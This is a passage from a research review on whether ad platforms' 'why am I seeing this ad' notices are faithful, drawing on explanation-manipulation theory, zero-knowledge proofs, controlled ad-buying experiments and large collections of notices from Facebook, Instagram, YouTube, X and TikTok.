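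The argument applies most strongly to the word "main". An examiner with access to the model can prove a notice false if it lists an input that the model never uses. But a platform has much more choice in how it ranks the inputs that the model does use. In the shoe-ad formula, 10·max(A, B) + 2·C, the shop visit (A) happened outside the platform. A platform that would rather not mention the visit can use leave-one-out, or Shapley values with a shop visitor as the baseline, and correctly report the evening (C) as the main parameter.

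### What a platform gains or loses by naming a factor

A platform and its users share some interests. If the platform wrongly infers that a user likes running, both benefit when the user corrects it, because the ads become more relevant. Users also see ads every day, so the platform has a long relationship to protect, but this encourages honesty only if users can discover false notices.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) describe two kinds of motive for hiding a factor. The law may forbid using it, or the company may want to protect a business secret, avoid bad press or stop users from gaming the system. These motives apply differently to three things an ad notice might mention.

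- **Off-platform tracking.** "You visited this shop's website" tells users that the platform receives data from other companies. Some may switch off that data, which could make its predictions less accurate. But the notice also directs attention to the shop that shared the data, and users who remember the visit will probably believe it.
- **Sensitive inferences.** The DSA bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, so a notice that named an inferred illness could amount to an admission. Leaving it out protects the platform, but it may also protect the user's privacy.
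- **The delivery model.** If a job ad reaches mostly men, naming the platform's own model makes the platform look responsible. A notice that lists only the advertiser's criteria makes the advertiser look responsible. A vague line such as "our systems predicted that you might be interested" costs the platform little and helps it answer the charge that it omitted delivery.

A company's motive to mislead suggests which omissions to look for, but it does not prove that they were intentional. A platform might leave out its delivery model because it designed the notice when advertisers made most of the choices, or because the notice has room for only three lines. Evidence of intent would have to be something like internal messages showing that staff had a more accurate explanation and rejected it. A breach of Article 26 does not depend on intent, so a regulator can find a notice unlawful without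 establishing it.

Researchers have shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, 2023) examines why they might do so and how it could harm society.

### Why one notice is not enough to detect a lie

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A man told that his white shoes are the problem can see that he is wearing them, but he can't check whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

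The mathematical version covers every possible yes-or-no rule that uses only permitted attributes. Each rule has an opposite that gives the reverse answer in every case. Exactly one rule in each pair matches the decision the person received, so half of the permitted rules fit that decision and the company can always give an innocent explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan apply this result to Facebook's ad notices. A user who follows running accounts and sees a shoe ad cannot tell whether "because you follow running accounts" is true.

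Comparing several people can expose a contradiction. If the bouncer admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes cannot have been the full reason. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such contradictions are to find by training 30 small neural networks on German Credit data. They chose four attributes a lender would want to hide: employment, age, foreign status, and combined sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another applicant's values changed 4.25 per cent of the decisions, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. They calculated that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident that the model did not discriminate.

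Contradictions are harder to prove for ads. Two people may both follow running accounts, but only one sees the shoe ad because another advertiser outbid the shop to reach the other person. A notice saying the ad was shown because of those accounts could still be true. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that their consistency test does not cover recommenders, because recommending one item does not rule out recommending another.

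Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data a group of users would need to check a company's explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with a region of similar cases where the rule is supposed to hold. The group pools its members' data, decisions and explanations, then checks whether each rule matches the decisions in its region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

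Regions can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example with d inputs, a straight-line explanation of certain cases is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most

$$\lambda = 3^{1-d}$$

of the population. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.16 billion, so a region would probably contain nobody else in the EU. The result covers gradients and LIME but not Shapley values, which do not define a region.

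This suggests that broad claims are easier to check than personal ones. Many users could test a claim about everyone who visited a shop's website, but a claim about one person's exact sequence of 4,000 actions may have no comparable cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that user groups can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. A group can still prove a particular notice false, for example if the notice names a purchase the user never made.

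### Testing the decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company's explanations become redundant once an auditor can query its model. Suppose an auditor can submit invented applicants to a bank and receive a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor can test for discrimination directly by comparing the bank's decisions about men and women. The explanations are unlikely to help, because the bank has no reason to choose ones that reveal discrimination.

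Full access to the code and training data does not change this conclusion. The examiner could check that the bank had implemented SHAP properly, but would have no uniquely correct explanation to compare the result with. Bordt and colleagues claim that an examiner who can query the model should design the tests independently and ignore the provider's explanations, though they do not claim that querying can answer every legal question.

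*XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study of auditing, found in experiments that explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, which is a reason not to ignore them completely. But it left the case of incorrect explanations to future research, so the reduction may disappear when the company has a reason to mislead.

The redundancy argument is convincing for discrimination but less convincing for ad notices. Article 26 gives users a right to the notice itself, so a regulator enforcing that right has to test whether the notice is true. Direct tests are still the best way to do this. For example, the regulator could rerun the model without the shop visit and compare the result with the notice.

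### Fixing the method by rule and fining false statements

If the problem is that platforms can choose among methods, regulators could choose for them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach. In its example, Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob has said he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation.

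Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's actual rule. To test whether cherry-picking could be detected, they generated ten explanations for each person in an income dataset. The simulated provider claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, but avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's code would have found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100.

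Providers can also choose a ranking rule after seeing the explanations. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend industry-wide standards that fix the method, the ranking rule, the computing budget and the seeds that control random steps in advance. They warn that reproducing a provider's result does not reveal which alternatives the provider tried and discarded. That matters less if the regulator has fixed the whole procedure, because the provider has no alternatives to choose from.

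The rule would have to be very detailed. Requiring SHAP would not be enough, because SHAP leaves open how to fill in the missing inputs. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which calculates provable bounds on Shapley values for neural networks, calls the definition of this step a central question. The rule would also have to specify the comparison group and how to combine thousands of events into categories. Even then, the platform would still control the model. A poor standard would also make every platform give the same misleading answer. If the rule required leave-one-out, for instance, every platform using the shoe-ad formula would name the evening as the explanation.

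Fines work only if someone can prove that a statement is false. If the chance of proof is 1 per cent, a €100 million fine has an expected cost of only €1 million. Fines are therefore better suited to precise statements, such as "we did not use your age", which an inspector can check against the model. They could also encourage platforms to give vague explanations, such as "your activity on Instagram", which are almost impossible to prove false, so the law would also need to require specific statements.

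### What a cryptographic proof establishes

If a regulator prescribes the explanation method but the company keeps its model secret, users need some assurance that the company followed the rule. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without revealing the income.

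Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this technique to LIME's weighted-sum explanations. Their system works as follows:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic *commitment* to its model. This works like a sealed envelope: it hides the model's weights but prevents the company from changing them later.
2. The company and the customer each supply a random number. Together, these numbers determine LIME's altered copies of the case, so the company cannot pick convenient ones.
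3. The company runs the committed model on the copies and calculates the LIME explanation.
4. It sends the customer the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly.
5. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof shows that the company's weighted sum is within a small margin of the best possible one, which takes less computation than repeating the whole search. Yadav and colleagues tested the system on datasets with 14 to 23 inputs, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six decision trees. For the neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

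The proof shows that the company ran the stated version of LIME on the committed model, but not that LIME describes the model well. LIME did much worse than Integrated Gradients in Pandey and colleagues' tests on long video histories, but a company could still produce a valid proof for LIME's explanations.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They treat faithfulness as a separate requirement and point out that a company could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations. To guard against this, they suggest a further proof about how the company trained the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZKAudit, a system that can prove a model's weights came from training on a committed dataset. It keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect whether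 someone manipulated the data before training.

Proving time is another obstacle for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of figures published by August 2026, lists a proving time of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. ExpProof used 300 altered copies for each explanation, so at 150 seconds per copy, one explanation would take 12.5 hours on one core. An ad-ranking model may be faster or slower to prove, since much of its size lies in lookup tables, and the platform could use many processors at once.

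The amount of computation a proof requires may also influence which method a company chooses. *ZK-Value* (2026), which proves Shapley-type scores for the value of training data, uses summary counts because a direct encoding scales poorly. A similar shortcut for ad notices would need its own faithfulness test, because a method that takes less computation to prove may describe the model less well.

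ZKAudit can also prove the result of any test that the company and an auditor agree on, so a proof doesn't have to involve an attribution method. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried the system on a small film recommender based on a Facebook design, and report that an audit of a recommender can cost as little as $10. For the shoe ad, a platform could prove the statement "without your shop visit and running accounts, this ad would have scored 2 instead of 12". This statement describes the test's result, so proving that the platform ran the test correctly also proves that the statement is true of the committed model. The user would still need evidence that this model chose the ad and that the platform had committed to the user's complete data.

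## Controlled experiments on live ad platforms

A cryptographic proof about a platform's model requires the platform's cooperation. Researchers without it can still buy ads or open accounts. If they set an ad's targeting criteria themselves, or control everything an account does, they can check the notice against what they know.

### Buying ads to check the notices

Andreou and colleagues gave 35 volunteers, recruited from co-workers and families, a browser extension that recorded the ads and notices they saw on Facebook. It collected 26,173 different ads. The researchers didn't know what targeting criteria the advertisers had set, so they ran 135 campaigns of their own, aimed at the volunteers.

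Reaching a few particular people through an ad system is hard. Campaigns with a potential audience below 20 often failed, so in some campaigns the researchers mixed the volunteers' contact details into lists of American voters or French phone numbers. They focused on the city where most of the volunteers lived, and for most campaigns they bid €25 per thousand showings, although Facebook typically suggested €7 to €8. They also chose the "Reach" objective, under which Facebook tries to show an ad to as many people as possible instead of looking for those likely to click. The ads promoted holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and each had its own wording so that the researchers could match every notice to a campaign. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and 14 volunteers supplied 254 notices.

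A single counterexample proves that notices can be wrong or incomplete, so a sample of fourteen people was enough to show this, but it was too small to prove that any kind of notice is always right. The high bids and the Reach objective also gave the delivery model less influence over who saw the ads than it has in an ordinary campaign. This suited a test of whether notices report the advertiser's criteria, but it makes the results a poor guide to ads for which the model does most of the selecting.

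### The one criterion that Facebook named

Most notices had two parts. The first, beginning "One reason you're seeing this ad", gave an attribute such as an interest. The second, beginning "There may be other reasons", gave an age range, a gender and a place. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted only people who had two or three chosen attributes, but each notice the volunteers saw named only one of those attributes.

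Facebook seemed to choose which attribute to name by a fixed rule. When two attributes were of the same type, the notice named the more common one, in all 52 notices from 23 campaigns. For example, an ad for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice about video games. When the types differed, the notice favoured demographic attributes, then interests, then membership of an uploaded contact list, and finally behaviours such as travel habits. All 61 campaigns that mixed types fitted this order, although some pairings were tested in only one to three campaigns. Andreou and colleagues said that their results suggested the rule but did not prove it.

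Such a rule selects the least informative attribute. Suppose an advertiser targets two million people with a sensitive behavioural attribute, and also requires that they use Facebook on a mobile device, as two billion users did. The notice would mention the mobile device and omit the sensitive attribute, which narrowed the audience a thousandfold. Andreou and colleagues warned that a malicious advertiser could hide its real criteria in this way.

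Other criteria never appeared in the notices. Three campaigns excluded people with a certain attribute, and no notice mentioned the exclusion. Three more used an attribute supplied by the data broker Acxiom, and the notices named Acxiom but not the attribute. When advertisers had uploaded contact details, the notice did not show whether they had used the person's email address or phone number.

The researchers also found criteria that they had never set. They specified no location in 65 campaigns, yet every notice suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near the volunteer's location. Because Facebook had written "may", Andreou and colleagues called these notices misleading and reserved "incorrect" for attributes stated as fact. They did not think that Facebook intended to mislead, and guessed that its software filled an empty location field with the user's own location.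 Even with the cautious wording, the location was a false mention, because the advertiser had not asked for it.

Facebook has changed its notices since 2018, and Benzaamia and colleagues include newer test campaigns in their four-platform study. The method is still sound. Researchers who set all the targeting criteria can prove, without any theory of explanation, that a notice left out a criterion or listed one they never set. But they don't know why the platform gave the ad slot to the holiday in Nice rather than to a rival's ad.

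### The same criteria with different audiences

*Discrimination through optimization* describes experiments that isolated the effect of ad delivery by keeping the targeting criteria fixed and changing the ad. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook, with five pictures for each. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and target audience, and linked to real job listings.

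The audiences differed widely. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi driver jobs reached an audience that was 75 per cent Black.

Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers used location as a substitute. They selected white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, using North Carolina's voter records, then inferred race from the region where each ad was shown. About 10 per cent of showings fell outside these regions, and this share varied little between ads.

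Competition from other advertisers can't explain the differences, because all the job ads competed for the same people at the same time. The remaining explanation is the content of the ads. Early viewers might have reacted differently to different ads, or Facebook's software might have predicted from the start who would respond to each one.

To test whether viewers' reactions or the platform's software caused the difference in who saw each ad, the researchers took pictures stereotypically of interest to men or to women and made them 98 per cent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the target audience was all adults in the United States, men made up about 60 per cent of the people shown the "masculine" squares and about 45 per cent of those shown the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so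 software must have classified the pictures. In a further test, the researchers swapped the pictures of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

The budget also affected who saw the ad. Lambrecht and Tucker had suggested that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them. The researchers ran one ad with the same targeting criteria at daily budgets from $1 to $50, and found that the share of men in the audience fell from over 55 per cent at the lowest budgets to under 45 per cent at the highest.

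### Why a list of criteria cannot report this

The lumber ad and the cashier ad had identical targeting criteria, so a notice listing only those criteria would be accurate but the same for both ads. If equal numbers of men and women were available to see the ads, a man was about nine times as likely as a woman to see the lumber ad. The notice would omit whatever produced that ratio, so it could not explain why a man saw the lumber ad and his sister saw the cashier ad.

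Adding "because you are a man" to the explanation would not necessarily make it faithful. The experiment showed that an ad's content changed the audience Facebook chose, but not which facts about each person the model used. The model might have used gender, the pages people liked, or thousands of past clicks that differ between men and women. If it did not use gender, the added line would be false even if 90 per cent of the audience were male. The result also describes groups, so a particular man might have seen the ad for reasons unrelated to his gender.

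An accurate notice could make a weaker claim, such as "our system predicted that you were more likely than other eligible people to click on this ad". This would at least tell the user that the platform made a choice. The experiments support this kind of claim as a general description of ad delivery, but confirming it for one person would require the platform's own records.

### Newer evidence from Meta and Google

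These experiments are seven years old, and Meta has changed its ad system since. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built the Variance Reduction System for housing ads and later extended it to job and credit ads. The system repeatedly compares the gender and estimated race of the people who have seen an ad with those of the people eligible to see it. It then raises or lowers the ad's bids to make the two groups more similar in makeup.

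In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. They used ads for products such as golf, hair care, university courses and insurance, and switched the system on by declaring an ad to be about housing. Each test audience had 30,000 voters, balanced by race and gender.

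They measured *variance*, which is roughly the share of an ad's showings that would have to move between groups for its audience to match the eligible one. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and the actual audience is 40 per cent men, the variance is 10 per cent. Without the correction, variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons, so the racial skew persisted. Variance by gender was below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18. These results don't show that Meta has fixed the gender skew seen in 2019, because the ads were different and none of them advertised lumber jobs.

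The variance figures have a weakness. Outsiders can't see the mix of eligible users that Meta works with, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. Measuring the corrected ads against their own average is bound to make them look good. The raw audiences for the hair-product ad avoid this problem:

| How the researchers declared the hair-product ad | Black share of the audience |
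|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The picture, text, budget and demographic make-up of the target audience were the same in every row. The label changed how Meta bid, which changed who saw the ad. Meta does not tell advertisers about these adjustments, so even an advertiser who wanted to write a complete notice could not include them.

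The largest measurement comes from researchers, most of whom work for Meta. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 "A/B tests", in which advertisers compare versions of a campaign. Meta randomly assigns users to the versions, so the groups that could see each version start out alike, and any difference between the people who actually see them arises afterwards. The study compared the average user who saw each version on 86 characteristics. In 22 per cent of these comparisons, the gap was more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

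As a check, they looked at 3,204 tests of another kind, in which Meta runs the whole selection process for two random groups but withholds the ad from one at the last moment. Both groups therefore go through the same selection, and only 0.16 per cent of the gaps were that large.

The 22 per cent figure may reflect advertisers' choices as well as the delivery model, since advertisers can give the versions different targeting criteria or budgets. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with identical and tightly restricted settings, the imbalance disappeared. But only three tests in the sample qualified, and a search over two years added just 17. This result seems to conflict with that of the job ads, which also had identical settings. The most likely explanation is that two versions of one company's ad seldom differ as much as a lumber ad and a cashier ad, and that fixing where an ad appears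 removes one way for audiences to diverge, but 20 tests are too few to settle the question.

Of the 86 characteristics, 14 have ordinary names, such as age group or number of friends. The other 72 are the numbers in a *user embedding*, a compressed description of each person that Meta uses to rank ads. Burtch and colleagues could measure a difference between two audiences on one of these numbers, but the number doesn't correspond to any word a notice could use. So Meta can detect the effects of delivery far better than any outsider but may still have trouble describing them to a user.

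Google's system shows a smaller skew. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a US state agency's search ads for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally and set no gender criterion. It ran two campaigns for 31 weeks with the same keywords, location and average budget. In the first, it told Google to maximise clicks, and in the second, to maximise conversions, which here meant further clicks on useful parts of the website. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0 per cent of the showings in the first campaign and 48.6 per cent in the second. The split in the second campaign fluctuated from week to week without a consistent skew.

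Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may be why a system optimising for clicks favoured them, but Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the cause. More men may also have searched for the keywords. That alone would not easily explain the gap between the campaigns, so the advertiser's objective probably contributed. A list of targeting criteria would omit the objective, because it specifies the result the advertiser wants and does not restrict who may see the ad.

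In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job ads with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

### Asking Facebook to show less of a topic

Article 26 also requires platforms to tell users, where applicable, how to change the main parameters. Meta lets users mark a topic "See less", and says that they will then get fewer ads on the topic and that advertisers will not be able to target them by an interest in it. Castleman and Korolova tested this setting in early 2024 with 201 Facebook users. They assigned 110 to parenting and 91 to body weight control, and asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark their topic "See less".

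The participants sent in their ads and notices in three rounds about a week apart, for a total of 3,868 ads. Many had seen no ads on their topic at first, so the researchers asked them to visit websites that send visitor data to Meta, such as those of Pampers or WeightWatchers. The researchers scored each ad 1 if it was about the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

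| Topic and group | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no change | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova found no statistically significant difference between the groups for either topic (p = 0.23 for parenting and 0.13 for weight control) and concluded that the "See less" control is ineffective, but their data don't quite support that conclusion. After adjusting for starting levels, the share of ads on the topic was lower among people who marked "See less" than in the comparison group, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for weight control. Each person supplied only seven or eight ads per round, and only 46 people in the parenting group and 28 in the weight group used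 the control, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It does rule out that the control reliably stops the ads, since people who used it still saw plenty of them.

For parenting, the control seemed to work less well for women aged 25 to 45, whom the researchers had identified in advance as the most likely new parents. Among people who had marked "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5 to 18.3 per cent for these women and fell from 18.7 to 4.1 per cent for everyone else. The difference was significant only at a lenient threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.085), and the weight-control topic showed no such pattern. Still, the parenting result would be expected if the control deletes a label such as "interested in parenting" while a model keeps making the same prediction from age, gender and browsing.

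Meta could therefore fully keep its promise about advertisers' criteria and still show users much the same ads. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a similar complaint from some TikTok users, who report that the "Not Interested" button fails to stop the feed from recommending more videos of the same kind.

### What the notices said under automated targeting

Castleman and Korolova sorted the notices into three types. *Activity-based* notices mentioned an activity, such as visiting the advertiser's website, and *interest-based* notices named an interest. *Generic* notices gave only age, gender, language or country, such as saying that an advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

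Of the notices for local ads, such as those for property or health services in one town, 67 per cent were generic, 17 per cent interest-based and 16 per cent activity-based. Most notices for ads on the two study topics were also generic, even a week after users had asked to see less of those topics. A user who checked why they were still seeing parenting ads would typically have read that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in America.

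Castleman and Korolova call the local notices unfaithful, meaning that they did not fit the content of the ads. Their study provides less evidence than the 2018 study about whether the notices were false, because the researchers had not placed the ads and did not know the criteria. For example, a dentist's ad might reach people in the dentist's own town with a notice that mentions only the United States. The dentist may have set no local criterion and left Meta's model to find nearby patients, in which case the notice would report the criteria correctly but omit the delivery decision that mattered most. Alternatively, the dentist may have specified the town and Meta may have left it out of the notice.

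The researchers favour the first explanation and connect it to Advantage+, Meta's automated targeting tools. They acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, because Meta does not publish which advertisers use those tools. Someone could test the two explanations directly by buying local ads with and without Advantage+ and collecting the notices, as Andreou and colleagues did.

### Accounts with a known history

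Researchers can test a platform's notice about its own model from the user side if they control an account's entire history. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou did this in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), using automated accounts on TikTok, which explains why it recommends particular videos. One account never commented on anything, yet for 34 per cent of the videos it received, TikTok's explanation included "You commented on similar videos".

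That statement is false under any baseline or attribution method, because an action that never happened cannot have influenced the recommendation. It is the clearest false mention in any of these experiments, and it concerns a learned model's choice rather than an advertiser's criteria. The result shows that a large platform can give users untrue reasons at scale, but the explanations were for videos, so it does not establish that ad notices contain similar errors. Other reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", were always present and told the user almost nothing.

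The method catches only a narrow class of errors. If the account had left a single comment, the researchers could not have told whether the same explanation was true. To find out whether comments matter, they would need pairs of accounts that differ only in commenting, and they would learn the average effect on a feed, not why a particular video appeared. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) summarises an audit of this type in which following an account had the greatest effect on the feed and watching a video had as much effect as liking it.

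*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that audits of the platform reproduce poorly and that their findings are valid only briefly. This makes it hard to test ad notices by experiment, because a company that continuously retrains its models can answer almost any experiment by pointing out that the model has changed.

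## Large collections of ad notices and public ad repositories

A collection that runs for months or years is less vulnerable than a single experiment to the objection that the model has since changed. Benzaamia and colleagues analysed 48,511 ad notices from volunteers in Germany who had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the ads a person sees and opens each ad's notice. The volunteers saw ordinary ads on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, so the collection shows what these platforms tell people in everyday use. But the researchers had not placed the ads and did not know what had determined who saw them.

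### Four criteria for a notice

Most of the notices, 38,011 of them, came from Facebook between 2017 and 2025. To compare the platforms, the researchers took a random sample of 500 ads a month from each one between September 2024 and March 2025, or 3,500 per platform. They derived four criteria from the DSA:

| Criterion | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|
| Detail | A specific value ("aged 18–24") or only a category ("your age") |
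| Who made the choice | The advertiser, the platform's systems, or no clear answer |
| Data source | The user's profile, activity on the platform, activity elsewhere, or data the advertiser uploaded |
| Accuracy | No omission of a factor that materially contributed, and no mention of one that had no influence |

A program scored the notices on detail, choice and data source by searching for typical phrases, such as "from your profile". It scored each reason separately, and one notice can contain several. The X notices that the researchers later matched to X's repository gave about 2.5 reasons on average.

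| Platform | Reasons with a specific value | Who made the choice | Reasons that state a data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 98.6% | Advertiser, where known | 84.3% of those the researchers could classify |
| Instagram | 99.6% | Advertiser 56%, platform 33% | 72% |
| X | 76.8% | Advertiser 88.6%, platform 0% | About 15% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | Not stated 84%, platform 11% | About 15% |

On YouTube, 98.9 per cent of the reasons were generic, such as "Your activity". A single notice could contain three nearly identical lines about Google's "estimation" of the user's interests. On X, no reason mentioned the platform's own algorithm. Some X notices cited the user's resemblance to followers of Steam, an online games shop, although X's software had presumably worked out that resemblance.

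Activity on other companies' websites and apps rarely appeared in the notices. It accounted for 2.7 per cent of the reasons on X, and 0.4 per cent of those on YouTube mentioned "websites you've visited". Of the Instagram reasons that stated a source, 86.8 per cent named activity on Meta's own services. The researchers could not see how often outside data had affected the ads, so these figures don't prove that the platforms hid any tracking, though they have a motive to play it down.

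The Facebook figures warrant extra caution because the extension had saved the data fields behind Facebook's notices instead of the text, so the researchers had to reconstruct the wording. They could match a data source to only 52.3 per cent of the reasons, and for interests and behaviour they could not determine whether the advertiser or Facebook had made the choice.

### What a precise notice can leave out

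Facebook's and Instagram's high scores for detail are weak evidence that their notices are faithful. "Aged 18 or over" and "lives in Germany" both count as precise because each gives a value, and 89 per cent of the reasons on Facebook concerned demographics, time or place. In the invented German campaign, a notice that gave just those age and location reasons was true but accounted for only 0.2 of the 10.2 bits of selection.

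A precise reason can also be false. The notices that Andreou and colleagues collected for their 2018 study suggested a location that the researchers had never set, and many of those statements would have passed a test that checked only for detail. YouTube's explanation "Your activity" is much less informative but also much harder to get wrong.

Benzaamia and colleagues rate Instagram's notices the best of the four overall, partly because these separate the advertiser's choices from the user's activity. A typical activity line told the user that they had interacted with posts and pages about household goods. The user may well recognise this as true, but can't tell from the wording whether that activity had any effect on the model's prediction.

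### Search terms on YouTube

To test accuracy, the researchers needed to make the same ads appear for several YouTube accounts. They used search terms, since advertisers can target people who search for phrases such as "Rent a car". Interests would have been a poor choice because if a notice had left one out, the researchers could not have known whether it had mattered.

Four new profiles made the same searches, 60 in all. Eleven ads appeared for every profile, but the notices beside them differed:

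| Profile | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|
| Not logged in | Time of day and general location |
| Logged in, personalised ads off | Time of day and general location |
| Logged in, personalised ads on, search history off | Time of day and general location |
| Logged in, personalised ads and search history on | Included search terms |

Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that YouTube relied on search terms but disclosed them selectively. If so, people who had restricted Google's use of their data received a less complete explanation. Their conclusion is the most likely one, but an advertiser can use several criteria in one campaign, so the same ad might have reached some profiles because of their location alone. The researchers do not describe a control profile that made no searches, which would have shown how often the eleven ads appeared without them.

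The eleven ads show that changing a privacy setting can change YouTube's explanation for the same ad, but they are too few to estimate how often its notices omit search terms. The researchers also cite earlier work by Medjkoune and others, which found that YouTube's notices did not disclose when an advertiser had chosen the specific videos its ad would run beside.

### Comparing notices with the repositories

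Outsiders can also compare an ad's notice with its entry in the platform's public repository. Meta's repository gives age, gender and location. Google's lists up to five broad categories, such as "Topics of interest", without values. X's gives detailed values in two lists, one for the groups an ad targets and one for those it excludes, but doesn't label each value's type, so "computer games" could be an interest, a topic or a keyword.

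Ads were often hard to find in the repositories. Using ID numbers, the researchers found 399 of 438 Instagram ads in Meta's repository, but only 181 of 351 Facebook ads. They searched within a year of the ads' appearance, when the entries should still have been there, and could not find out why so many were missing. Google's notices and repository share no ID number, so the researchers matched ads by video address and found a unique entry for only 189 of the 3,500 ads. They matched 1,458 ads on X.

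For each matched ad, they checked whether the repository had an entry for every type of reason in the notice. The table gives the number of reasons with no matching entry, calculated from their percentages.

| Reason in the notice | Meta | Google | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or similar | 0 of 580 | – | 4 of 1,064 |
| Location | 0 of 565 | 0 of 189 | 0 of 1,427 |
| Interests or behaviour | 422 of 422 | 33 of 79 | 175 of 257 |
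| Advertiser's customer list | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 409 of 440 |
| Similarity to an existing audience | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 | 429 of 432 |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | 11 of 11 | – | 57 of 84 |
| Time of day | – | 131 of 131 | – |

Overall, 46.5 per cent of the reasons in Google's notices and 28.9 per cent of those in X's had no counterpart in the repository. The same calculation for Meta gives 28 per cent. Most of Google's missing reasons were "time of day", which reveals little about anyone. Without that reason, Google's share falls to 24 per cent.

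Meta's repository omits 422 reasons about interests and behaviour. Most of these probably describe Meta's own inferences, since 97 per cent of such reasons on Instagram did. A platform could defend leaving them out if it read its duty as covering only the advertiser's intentions. It would struggle to defend the other 31 omissions, which concern targeting that the advertiser chose. These involve customer lists, lookalike audiences (people who resemble the advertiser's customers) and records of who visited the advertiser's website.

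On X, the values often differed too. One user read that an advertiser wanted people interested in data centres, while the repository listed laptop computers and desktops. Where the notice gave an interest in luxury, the repository listed luxury cruises, Louis Vuitton and Gucci. X's software might have broadened the advertiser's criteria, or the notice might have summarised them. Some mismatches may also come from how the researchers sorted the unlabelled entries, because they treated every hashtag as a keyword and every account name as a lookalike audience.

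Benzaamia and colleagues counted only reasons that were in the notice but missing from the repository. They ignored reasons that were in the repository but missing from the notice, because one ad can reach different people in different ways. Their figures still show some large gaps of this second kind. X's repository listed keywords or other contextual criteria for 991 of the matched ads, while only 9 notices mentioned any. Google's repository showed the use of customer lists for 131 ads, but only one notice did. Advertisers can use such lists to exclude existing customers, so the other 130 notices need not be false. However, they may have omitted the reason that the user was eligible and a previous customer was not.

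Agreement between a notice and a repository is weak evidence that either is faithful. All 580 of Meta's entries for age and gender matched the notices, probably because both come from the advertiser's saved settings. They would still match if the model had ignored age. A conflict is more informative, but it doesn't always mean that one record is false, since a notice about delivery and a repository entry about the advertiser's criteria can differ and both be true.

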